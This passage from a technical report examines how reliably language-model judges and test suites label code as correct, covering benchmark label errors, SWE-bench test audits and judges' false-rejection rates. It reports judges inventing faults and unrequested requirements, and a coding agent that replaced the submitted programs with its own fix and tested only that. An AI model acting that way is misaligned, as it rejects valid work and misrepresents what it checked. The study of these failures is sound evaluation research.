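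### Artefacts of the running environment

A program can also fail for reasons unrelated to its logic. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 120 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and confirmed the labels in a simulator. A closer look at modules with very few wrong outputs showed that six of the "faulty" ones were functionally equivalent to the correct ones.

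Three of the six differ from the reference only at the start of the simulation. In two of these, the reference sets its output to zero before the first clock tick, although the specification mentions no reset. This causes one mismatch in each module, out of 100 samples for one and 199 for the other. The other three of the six contain explicit time delays, which make the simulated output lag behind the test's clock, but their logic is identical to the reference.

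These six false rejections by the simulator made the judges look much worse than they were, because the benchmark counted a false acceptance whenever a judge correctly passed one of the six modules. Across 12 judges, the six modules produced 59 of the 118 apparent false acceptances. They also falsely suggested that most judges missed 30–50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator; all of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. Mahmud removed the six pairs from the main results.

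Tests of ordinary software have similar problems. The scripts supplied with Jin and Chen's collection count process start-up time towards the program's time limit and can check for a result before it arrives. For these reasons, many correct programs failed their own tests on Farrag's busy Windows machine.

Formatting can also make test labels wrong. Of 528 distinct faulty MBPP programs, 277 would not compile, mostly because of bad indentation. After Farrag restored the indentation, 28 of them matched a canonical program with no known defect. Jin and Chen instructed judges to ignore indentation, so a judge that followed the instruction and passed one of these programs was marked wrong.

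### The program around a function

Step labels can also be wrong because a function's result can depend on the functions it calls. Nechnech and colleagues found 89.4% agreement between testing functions inside the reference program and testing them inside the candidate's own program, with a range of 89.2% to 89.6% across the models they trained.

The remaining 10.6%, about 4,600 functions, can include errors by either method. The reference program gives the better label for candidate B's `second_largest`, but in other cases the candidate's own program does. For example, another candidate's `distinct` might return the numbers in descending order and its `second_largest` take the second item, which makes the program correct. Inside the reference program, where the list is ascending, that `second_largest` returns 9 for `[9, 9, 4]` and fails.

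The 89.4% agreement rate shows that the choice of surrounding program changes few labels overall, but it gives little indication of how many labels are right. Both methods use the same tests, so they agree even when a test is too weak or expects the wrong output. For example, the shoe-pairing function would pass its empty-input test in either program. Functions that call no other function also raise the rate, because they almost always get the same label in both programs. Agreement must be lower among functions that do call others, where the choice of program matters.

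### Tests stricter than the requirement

For large software projects, researchers usually take both tasks and tests from the project's history. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives a model a repository and the text of a GitHub issue (a bug report or request). The model writes a patch, a set of code changes, without seeing the tests. The tests come from the change that originally fixed the issue. Developers wrote them to confirm that one fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work.

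*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The issue requires that a date-selection field not crash when someone submits a very large year, month or day, but it doesn't specify what the field should return instead. The test passes only if the field returns the string "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

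Other tests depend on details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the code checker pylint whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so many valid patches fail before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

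When tests are strict, a pass label can also partly reward a model for remembering the original fix from training. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task included the detail that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1.

To estimate how common strict tests are, Aggarwal and Hu gave each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged a task only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks whose tests were already known to be strict or sound, this procedure flagged 89% of the tasks with strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests.

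Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already screened for problems of this kind. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed the loosened tests. Some of these patches are probably still wrong, since loosening any test lets more programs through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap is good evidence that many of the original fail labels were false rejections, but 61% likely overestimates their share.

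### How common faulty repository tests are

Several groups have audited repository-level tests since the start of 2026. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common problem was tests that enforced specific implementation details (35.5%), followed by tests for behaviour that the description left out (18.8%). The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample included only tasks that a strong model had trouble solving. Even if every other task were sound, though, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

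OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the remaining tasks. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents.

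*SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the official tests of three benchmarks from 0 to 100, and kept only tasks whose tests scored at least 80. This removed 37% of SWE-bench Pro, 7% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 3% of DeepSWE, a smaller benchmark. Repository tests vary a lot in quality from one collection to another.

The largest audit, reported in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), started with 21,099 tasks from three public training sets. It kept the 17,861 that passed the standard check, in which the tests must fail on the original code and pass after the reference patch. An agent that could run code then wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task to see whether the tests would accept them. The reference patch itself failed to fix the issue in 5.2% of the tasks.

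| Audit | Tasks | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 hard tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 59.4%, faulty tests or description |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 23%, tests too strict |
| OpenAI | 731, SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers), any serious flaw |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731, SWE-bench Pro | 35%, tests too strict |
| *SWEPatchTest* | 731, SWE-bench Pro | 37%, low test quality |
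| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 17,861 training tasks | 30.0%, tests too weak; 52.5%, any mismatch between tests and issue |

The audits of SWE-bench Pro give similar totals but don't measure the same thing. Aggarwal and Hu flagged more tasks for strict tests alone than OpenAI's agents did for all flaws, so their thresholds for calling a test too strict must differ. All these audits except OpenAI's first relied on language models to find the faults. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that a typical repository test suite gives clean labels.

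Adding tests to catch wrong patches can cause correct ones to be rejected. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens weak tests in SWE-bench by adding ones that reach untested code and reject plausible but wrong patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. The final tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), though some of those rejections may still be wrong.

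### Training with unreliable tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues also measured how weak tests affect training. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on those tasks by reinforcement learning, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 200 updates, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a 483-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 updates.

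The weaker tests made progress look better during training. By update 250, the model had apparently mastered 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests, against 29.0% with the stronger ones. Some of that difference must have come from wrong solutions that the original tests accepted. Most comparisons in the study use a single training run, so the exact size of the gain from stronger tests is uncertain, but the model trained with them did better at every point where the researchers compared the two.

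When a model writes its own tests, developers may have no trusted solution to repair them with. In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a public dataset of programs that had been kept because they passed tests written by the same model. A much larger model judged only 48% of the programs correct. Their method, also called DSTC, tries to get usable preference pairs from such programs and tests in two steps.

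DSTC first selects programs and tests together. The model writes several of each for a task, and a script runs every program on every test. The preferred example pairs the program that passes the most tests with the hardest test it passes (the one that the fewest programs pass). The dispreferred example pairs the easiest test that at least one program fails with the weakest program that fails it. DSTC then joins each program to its test in one text, with a sentence between them stating that the code should satisfy the test, and trains the model on the joined text.

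Joining the program and the test in one text changes what the label means. A program that passes a wrong test may be faulty, but it does pass that test. Suppose the preferred program, candidate B, is paired with a test that wrongly expects 9 for `[9, 9, 4]`. B does return 9, so the joined text is consistent. Training on it still makes the model more likely to produce a faulty program, so joining can reduce the harm from a wrong test but not eliminate it.

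Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked the selected pairs with tests from the larger model:

| Pairs in which | Baseline | DSTC |
|---|---|---|
| the preferred program is correct | 45.1% | 51.9% |
| the dispreferred program is correct | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| only the preferred program is correct | 26.2% | 36.9% |

By subtraction, the share of reversed pairs, in which only the dispreferred program is correct, falls from 4.2% to 1.7%. Both programs are wrong in about 46% of the DSTC pairs, so most of the bad pairs are not reversed.

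The effect on StarCoder2-15B-Instruct depended on the training method and the benchmark:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| DPO with DSTC | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 62.8% | 74.9% |
| KTO with DSTC | 73.8% | 75.9% |

KTO lowered the HumanEval score by more than nine points with ordinary pairs from self-written tests, but raised it slightly with DSTC. On MBPP, DSTC made little difference and was slightly worse than plain DPO. Both steps seem to matter on HumanEval, where DPO scored 72.0% without the joined texts and 71.3% without the selection step.

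## How often judges reject correct code

In most measurements, judges reject correct code far more often than they accept faulty code, but false-rejection rates range from under 2% to over 90%. The studies differ in what the judge was shown, which model did the judging and what the researchers used as ground truth, so a rate is hard to interpret without those details.

### Predicting whether a function passes its tests

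Nechnech and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge. Its input was the source code and unit tests of one function, without the other functions in the program. It output 1 if it predicted that every test would pass and 0 otherwise, followed by a one-sentence reason. It did not run any code. The researchers compared its predictions with the real test results for 88,469 functions, all written by the 3-billion-parameter model they were training.

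Most judges have to interpret a written requirement, but this one only had to work out what a short function returns for a few small inputs. Weak or mistaken tests don't distort the measurement either, because the correct judgment depends only on whether the function passes the tests, even if they expect the wrong output.

| Functions that, when run | Judge agreed | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| fail a test | 94.1% | 5.9% false acceptance |
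| pass every test | 52.2% | 47.8% false rejection |
| all functions | 73.2% | |

For functions that pass, the judge agreed with execution only about half the time. The overall agreement rate of 73.2% hides this because it averages that low rate with a very high one for functions that fail. It lies almost exactly midway between the two, so about half of the sampled functions must have passed. A judge that was wrong 26.8% of the time on both passing and failing functions would also score 73.2%, but its errors would not be concentrated on the passing ones.

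The average also depends on the proportion of functions that pass. In the training data, about 2.5 functions pass for each one that fails. With that mix, the same judge would agree with the execution results on about 64% of functions, compared with 71% if every function were simply labelled as passing.

The judge's accuracy on a function depended little on whether the rest of the program worked. It accepted about 52% of passing functions, both in programs that passed the dataset's tests and in programs that failed them. It rejected 94.8% of failing functions in failing programs and 92.4% of those in passing programs, so nearly all of its wrong labels were on correct functions. Failing functions in passing programs are the conflicts between step labels and outcome labels that seemed to matter most for training, and the judge would still label most of them as failing.

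### Judging a program against its requirement

Judges more often receive a written requirement and a program but no tests. Jin and Chen measured both kinds of error in this setting, using their pairs of correct and faulty programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The faulty programs contain injected errors, such as a missing step or the wrong operator. They used the benchmarks' labels as the ground truth.

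Five models judged every program under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The false-rejection rates below are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 35.4% |
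| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 49.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45.6% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 83.3% |
| Average | 41.9% | 60.7% |

Even the most accepting judge rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model stricter. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, whose rejection rate for correct MBPP programs rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

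The stricter verdicts caught only a few more faults. According to Farrag, who calculated the overall averages from Jin and Chen's results, false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The longest prompt therefore reduced false acceptance by less than 4 percentage points while raising false rejection by nearly 19.

Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect. It raised the average false-rejection rate to 51.0%, but Mistral Small accepted more programs on all three benchmarks. Its false-rejection rate on MBPP fell from 60.9% to 47.8%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted on HumanEval rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. Some judges were also lenient with particular kinds of fault. For example, Mistral Small accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs under both of the shorter prompts.

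These rates are somewhat imprecise. Jin and Chen report the average for the longest prompt on QuixBugs as 56.5% in one place and 51.0% in another. The wrong labels in the benchmarks are a more serious problem.

### Newer judges on the same programs

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models from six companies. The programs and prompts were the same, apart from small changes to the system prompt. Farrag also included the Java translations of HumanEval. On the audited labels, which cover 424 correct and 612 faulty programs, the judges' false-rejection rates were:

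| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| All six | 10.6% | 16.0% |

The judges accepted very few faulty programs, 1.0% under the shortest prompt and 0.8% under the longest. Their false-rejection rate was highest for the Java translations, at 21.5% under the longest prompt, compared with 8.8% for the original Python versions. Part of that gap comes from the faulty Java translations that the audit missed.

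To compare the old and new judges fairly, Farrag also scored the new ones exactly as Jin and Chen had scored theirs, using the original labels. Farrag's final calculation used the adjudicated labels.

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
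| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop is from the first row to the second. Better models probably explain most of it, but the sampling settings, the system prompt and how the models were accessed also changed, and Farrag can't separate the effects of these changes. Label errors can't explain the drop, because both rows use the same labels.

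The remaining drops come mainly from better labels, although the third row also includes the Java programs and uses a stricter rule for reading the verdicts. The fourth row should be closest to the judges' true error rate, though it may be slightly too low because the search for faults favoured the judges. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct, the rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%. Overall, these six models wrongly reject roughly 4% to 9% of short, correct programs, depending on the prompt and on how strictly one defines correct.

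Nobody has recalculated the older models' rejection rates with the adjudicated labels. Those rates would presumably fall too, but faulty labels can account for only a small part of a rate like 60.7%, because the newer models judged the same faulty programs and rejected only 20.3% of all programs labelled correct.

In the replication, the longest prompt still made judges stricter, raising the false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points on the audited labels, compared with 18.8 points in the original study. The relative increase was similar, as the prompt multiplied false rejections by about 1.45 in the original study and by between 1.4 and 1.6 in the replication, depending on the labels. Among 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from pass to fail under the longest prompt and 22 changed from fail to pass.

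Stronger models from the same families did better. Under the longest prompt and on the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, against 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, against 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Some of the remaining rejections are probably justified, given how many faults the audit had missed.

A more capable judge does not necessarily reject less correct code, however. Farrag also tried a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra. It accepted none of the 157 faulty HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. The six ordinary judges rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs. The agent could run code, so its verdicts are not strictly judge labels, but it made little use of this ability to check the submitted programs. In 168 of the 171 runs in which it issued commands, it first replaced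 the submitted program with its own fix and tested only that.

### Judging hardware modules

The bias also appears in hardware code. Mahmud gave judges a specification and a single Verilog module, and asked whether the module was correct or buggy, with the option to abstain. The judges could not run a simulation, and gave their verdict before their reason. The main set has 114 pairs, after Mahmud removed six that were mislabelled. In 97 of them, the faulty module contains a real mistake by a code-writing model rather than an injected error.

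There were twelve judges, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 twice because it ran both with and without extended thinking.

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% |
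| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Eleven of the twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, so they differ almost entirely in how much correct code they reject. In total, the twelve judges made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the false acceptances. Among the other judges, false rejections outnumber false acceptances by almost ten to one.

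A judge that failed every module would have a false-acceptance rate of zero, so a low rate does not by itself show that a judge can detect faults. Mahmud therefore checked the reasons behind all 1,309 correct fail verdicts. Two models assessed the judges' explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed the explanations that the models marked as false. In 94% of cases the judge had identified the real fault, so most of the strict judges were detecting faults and not just rejecting everything. Llama 3.3 70B was again the exception, as it failed 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

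GPT-5.4, the larger version of the judge in the STEP-KTODER experiment, also has a higher false rejection rate (28.9%) than false acceptance rate (3.5%). The two studies differ in programming language, in what the judge sees and in the question it answers, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But the similar pattern makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 mini's strictness came only from how Nechnech and colleagues set up their test.

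Larger models and extra reasoning didn't reliably reduce false rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected more correct modules than Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller but newer model, and extended thinking left Haiku's false-rejection rate unchanged. All twelve judges were wrong about one module, but its specification conflicted with the reference.

Mahmud also tested whether artificial faults accurately measure false acceptance. For 42 designs, the judges saw both a real mistake by a code-writing model and a version of the reference with a single altered operator or value. They missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. False rejection rates were similar, at 22% and 21%, as expected, because the correct module was the same in both cases.

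Judges probably accept faulty code more often on real training candidates than the 1.0% and 0.8% in Farrag's replication suggest. Farrag reused Jin and Chen's faulty programs, which contain injected faults, whereas a model in training makes its own mistakes. The 5.9% false acceptance rate for GPT-5.4 mini is probably a better guide because it was measured on a model's own mistakes, although seeing the tests gave that judge an advantage.

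### Evidence of lenient judges

Two studies suggest that judges are not uniformly strict. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, where functions often rely on other code. Developers wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The judges saw a description, the function's signature and one implementation, but no tests.

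The researchers used test results as the ground truth for whether code was correct. They first removed tasks whose reference solution failed its own tests, and tasks whose tests accepted an empty or dummy function. These checks catch only the very weakest tests, so some of the remaining labels may still be wrong.

The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, and its errors went both ways:

| GPT-4-turbo | Java | Python |
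|---|---|---|
| False rejection | 28% | 54% |
| False acceptance | 50% | 35% |

In Java the judge was lenient, accepting half of the faulty functions. In Python it was strict, accepting only 46% of the correct functions, but it still accepted 35% of the faulty ones, so its verdicts carried little information. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The smaller judges were worse, and some did no better than chance.

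GPT-4-turbo's errors depended heavily on whether a human or a model had written the code. All of the human-written functions had passed their tests, but it rejected 47% of the Java ones. For model-written Java functions, it overestimated the share that were correct by 19 to 41 percentage points, depending on which model had written them. The overestimate was largest for its own functions, although Crupi and colleagues found this preference for its own code to be very small. Training candidates are model-written, so with a judge like this one, accepting incorrect code would be a bigger concern than rejecting correct code.

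The tasks themselves explain some of the judges' leniency. The researchers inspected a sample of false acceptances from all eight judges and attributed 27% to ambiguous descriptions. Another 32% arose because the description didn't specify which other parts of the project the function needed to use. But missing context doesn't fully explain the leniency, because the results were much the same for functions that depend only on the standard library.

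Crupi and colleagues then took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They made two new versions of each, one with an injected fault and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions. GPT-4-turbo had caught a far smaller share of the faults that models made themselves, which agrees with Mahmud's finding that artificial faults are easier to catch. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java versions and 36% of the harmless Python versions. Some of its success with injected faults may therefore come from rejecting any code that looks slightly unusual.

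The other study, *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models fill in a missing piece of code, called a completion. Besides running tests, it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score each completion's relevance to the surrounding code and its helpfulness, each from 0 to 5. To check the judge, three people scored 450 completions by hand.

The judge's total differed from the average human score by more than two points in 50 cases. It was too high in 31 of these and too low in 19. In 19 of the 31 cases where the total was too high, the judge had missed a subtle error, such as a loop that ran one step too far. In the other 12, it had given credit for extra code that nobody had asked for. Most of the scores that were too low were for documentation that was brief but accurate.

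This is weak evidence against a strict bias in pass or fail labels, because a nearly correct completion can reasonably score well on relevance and helpfulness. Also, only 31 of the 450 scores, about 7%, were generous. More strikingly, Mistral Medium 3.5 received the highest average score of the nine models, 9.22 out of 10, but only 32.1% of its completions passed the tests. GPT-5.5's completions passed most often, at 43.5%, and averaged 6.11.

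In C#, the judge gave Mistral Medium 3.5's completions an average helpfulness score of 9.26, although none of them passed the tests and their measured similarity to the reference code was zero. Such an extreme mismatch may be due to a processing error in the tests or the scores. Even without this result, the models rank very differently by score than by test results, so a high helpfulness score is a poor substitute for a pass label.

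### Where the bias remains

The bias towards strictness is clearest when a judge gives a pass or fail verdict on short, self-contained code. In these cases it appears in Python, Java and Verilog, with and without tests in the prompt, and in models from every company in these studies. It is much less consistent for functions from real projects with vague descriptions, where the best judge in the 2025 study was biased in opposite directions for Java and Python. Helpfulness scores, if anything, tend to be generous. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's errors will be false rejections without checking the judge on the kind of code and question at hand.

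The choice of model matters at least as much. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were among the stricter judges of Verilog in the recent studies, as was GPT-6 Luna on Python and Java. GPT-6 Luna may look worse than it is, because the benchmark has faulty labels and the strictest judge could also be the most careful. Farrag doesn't give an adjudicated rate for each model. Still, replacing GPT-5.4 mini with a judge from another family could well reduce false rejections.

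Farrag's models rejected about two thirds fewer correct programs than Jin and Chen's older models did on the same programs, with the same labels and prompts. The newer models still rejected correct programs at a higher rate than they accepted faulty ones. On the adjudicated labels, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones when they gave only a verdict, and the gap was wider when they also had to explain and fix.

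By that standard, the judge in the STEP-KTODER experiment was very strict. Its false-rejection rate of 47.8% is closer to the rates of Jin and Chen's older models than to those of Farrag's newer ones, even though the judge could see the tests. None of these studies tested a newer model on the judge's task, predicting test results for single functions, so it is unclear how far this rate would fall with a judge from late 2026.

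## Why judges that only read code reject it

A judge can reject correct code because it misunderstands what the code does or what the code is supposed to do. Jin and Chen's judges had to interpret a written requirement, so they could make both mistakes. Nechnech and colleagues gave the STEP-KTODER judge tests instead of a requirement, yet it rejected 47.8% of the functions that passed. Its errors must therefore come mainly from misunderstanding what the code does, or from how the prompt asked for the answer.

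### Tracing values without running the code

To predict a test result, a judge has to follow the values through the function. For the input `[9, 9, 4]` to candidate A, the correct solution to the second-largest-number task, this means removing the duplicate 9, sorting the rest into `[4, 9]`, checking that the length is greater than 1, and taking the second item from the end, which is 4. A Python interpreter carries out each step exactly, but a language model has to predict the result from the text, and a mistake at any step usually changes the final value.

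Such slips mostly cause false rejections. If the function is correct, a wrongly predicted value won't match the expected output, so the function appears to fail. The judge still rejects a faulty function unless the mispredicted value happens to equal the expected output.

The CRUXEval benchmark measures how often models correctly predict what a Python function returns for a given input. It has 800 generated functions of 3 to 13 lines. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on records of running Python programs, predicts 85.0% of these outputs correctly, and 91.4% on HumanEval programs. Strings make up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong predictions. This is likely because models read text in tokens of several characters, which makes single characters hard to track.

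So a model trained to follow execution still gets about one output in seven wrong on very short functions, although training does help. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training Code World Model and Qwen2.5-7B both to solve competition problems and to predict outputs. The trained models reliably predicted what their own solutions would return, whereas earlier work had found models unreliable at this. They were somewhat worse at output prediction than models trained on that task alone.

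Researchers have studied this ability much less than code writing. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a review that counted 156 code benchmarks, 86 of them for code generation. Of the studies listed in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), Hora's is the closest to the STEP-KTODER judge's task. Hora asked GPT-4 to predict whether tests of Python's standard library would pass.

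These results come from models other than GPT-5.4 mini, the STEP-KTODER judge. The judge's task was easier than output prediction because the tests showed the expected outputs, but also harder because the required answer left almost no room to write out its reasoning.

### One suspected failure is enough

The STEP-KTODER judge could accept a function only if it expected the function to pass every test. Functions had about 5.5 tests each, so the judge had several chances to reject a correct one by mistake.

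As an illustration, suppose the judge wrongly predicts a failure on 11% of the tests that a correct function passes, and that these false alarms are independent of each other. The chance of getting through 5.5 tests without a false alarm is

$$0.89^{5.5} \approx 0.53$$

The judge would then reject about 47% of correct functions, close to the measured 47.8%. Other rates give:

| False alarms per test | Correct functions rejected |
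|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 11% | 47% |
| 15% | 59% |

The last row corresponds to Code World Model's error rate on CRUXEval, if every wrong prediction led to a rejection.

The same rule hides the judge's mistakes on faulty functions. Suppose a function fails exactly one of its 5.5 tests, and the judge also overlooks 11% of failing tests. To accept the function, the judge must overlook that one failure and raise no false alarm on the other 4.5 tests. The chance of this is $0.11 \times 0.89^{4.5}$, or about 6.5%, and the measured false-acceptance rate was 5.9%. A judge with no bias on single tests could therefore look very strict when it labels whole functions.

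This doesn't show that the judge really worked this way, because the 11% was chosen to fit the result, not measured. Many faulty functions fail several tests, which would push false acceptance below 6.5%. False alarms are also unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misunderstands one line will probably get several tests wrong together. The false alarm rate per test would then have to be higher than 11% to produce the same number of rejections. One way to check the explanation would be to sort the judge's errors by the number of tests per function. If the explanation is right, correct functions with more tests should be rejected more often.

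Similarly, a judge that reads a requirement needs only one suspected failure to reject a program, because a correct program must work for every permitted input. This judge also has to decide which inputs are permitted, and it can get that wrong.

### Functions the judge could not see

The STEP-KTODER judge read each function without the other functions in the program. If it were labelling candidate A's `second_largest`, it would see the line `values = distinct(nums)` but not the code of `distinct`. It could infer from the name that `distinct` removes duplicates, but not whether the function sorts its result. If `distinct` returned unsorted numbers, `second_largest` would fail some tests, so the judge could only guess the label.

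When a program is split into functions, the main function normally calls at least one of the others. With about 2.8 functions per program, roughly a third of all functions would call another, and more would if helper functions also call each other.

Crupi and colleagues examined 15 false rejections by each of their eight judges and found that missing context was also a cause. Some judges objected to code elements they couldn't see, including parts of Java's standard library. This was less common than misunderstandings or invented faults, but those judges saw complete functions from real projects and had a description of what each should do. Nobody has measured how much the missing functions contributed to the STEP-KTODER judge's errors.

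### Invented faults and requirements

When a judge given a written requirement rejects a program labelled correct, its explanation is usually that the program's logic is wrong. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 explanations for rejections of programs labelled correct and assigned each a main category. The table illustrates each category with a made-up complaint about candidate A.

| Reason for rejecting | Share | Example complaint about candidate A |
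|---|---|---|
| wrong or missing logic | 48.2% | "It doesn't handle repeated numbers." |
| added requirement | 14.1% | "It should raise an error if the list contains text." |
| boundary error | 13.2% | "The condition `> 1` should be `>= 1`." |
| misread requirement | 11.7% | "For `[9, 9, 4]` it should return 9." |
| eight other categories | 12.8% | "Sorting the whole list is too slow." |

Wrong or missing logic was the most common complaint from each of the five judges, and they often gave no example input that would expose the fault. Complaints about speed, style or numerical precision were rare, so higher standards of craftsmanship alone don't explain the rejections. Llama 3.1 8B produced 217 of the 589 added requirements, and GPT-4o produced 169 of the 553 supposed boundary errors. Jin and Chen suggest that judges treat the possibility of a boundary mistake as proof of one because such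 mistakes are so common in real code.

The categories describe what a judge claimed, which may differ from why it rejected the program. A judge that traced the code wrongly and a judge that made up a fault could both fall under "wrong or missing logic". Some complaints were also justified, because the benchmarks include faulty programs labelled as correct.

Crupi and colleagues examined cases in which judges rejected correct code. In 33% of them, the judge criticised statements that weren't in the code or said a requirement was missing when the code implemented it. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood what a statement does. Most of the eight judges were small models from 2023 and 2024, so these shares may not apply to newer judges.

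In hardware code, judges often misapply the rules of the language. One correct Verilog module in Mahmud's benchmark shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in an 8-bit wire. Verilog's rules widen the whole calculation to 8 bits to match the wire, so shifting 12 by two places gives 48. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with a stated confidence of 0.98, on the grounds that the shift keeps only 4 bits, which would give 0.

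Mahmud sorted the 86 false rejections by five of the judges, 61 of them by GPT-4.1 mini:

| Subject of the mistake | False rejections |
|---|---|
| bit widths, state encodings, logic tables or ports | 38 |
| timing, reset behaviour or waveforms | 30 |
| legal constructs that the judge considered invalid or bad practice | 15 |
| a verdict that the judge's own explanation contradicted | 3 |

Five of the 38 are rejections of the one module whose specification conflicts with its reference, so the judges had good reason to reject it. In many of the mistakes about timing and reset behaviour, the judge adds a requirement of the kind Jin and Chen describe. For example, a judge might insist on a reset style that isn't in the specification.

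A judge's explanation can also be unreliable when its verdict is right. Jin and Chen took the faulty programs that their judges correctly rejected under the longest prompt and had GPT-4o compare each explanation with the known fault. Depending on the judge and benchmark, the explanation gave the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is easy to get right because "incorrect output" fits most faults. The figures for the type of fault are low partly because of wording. In one case, a judge correctly pointed to a loop that stopped too early, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it called the fault missing logic instead of a wrong value.

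### Giving the verdict before the reasons

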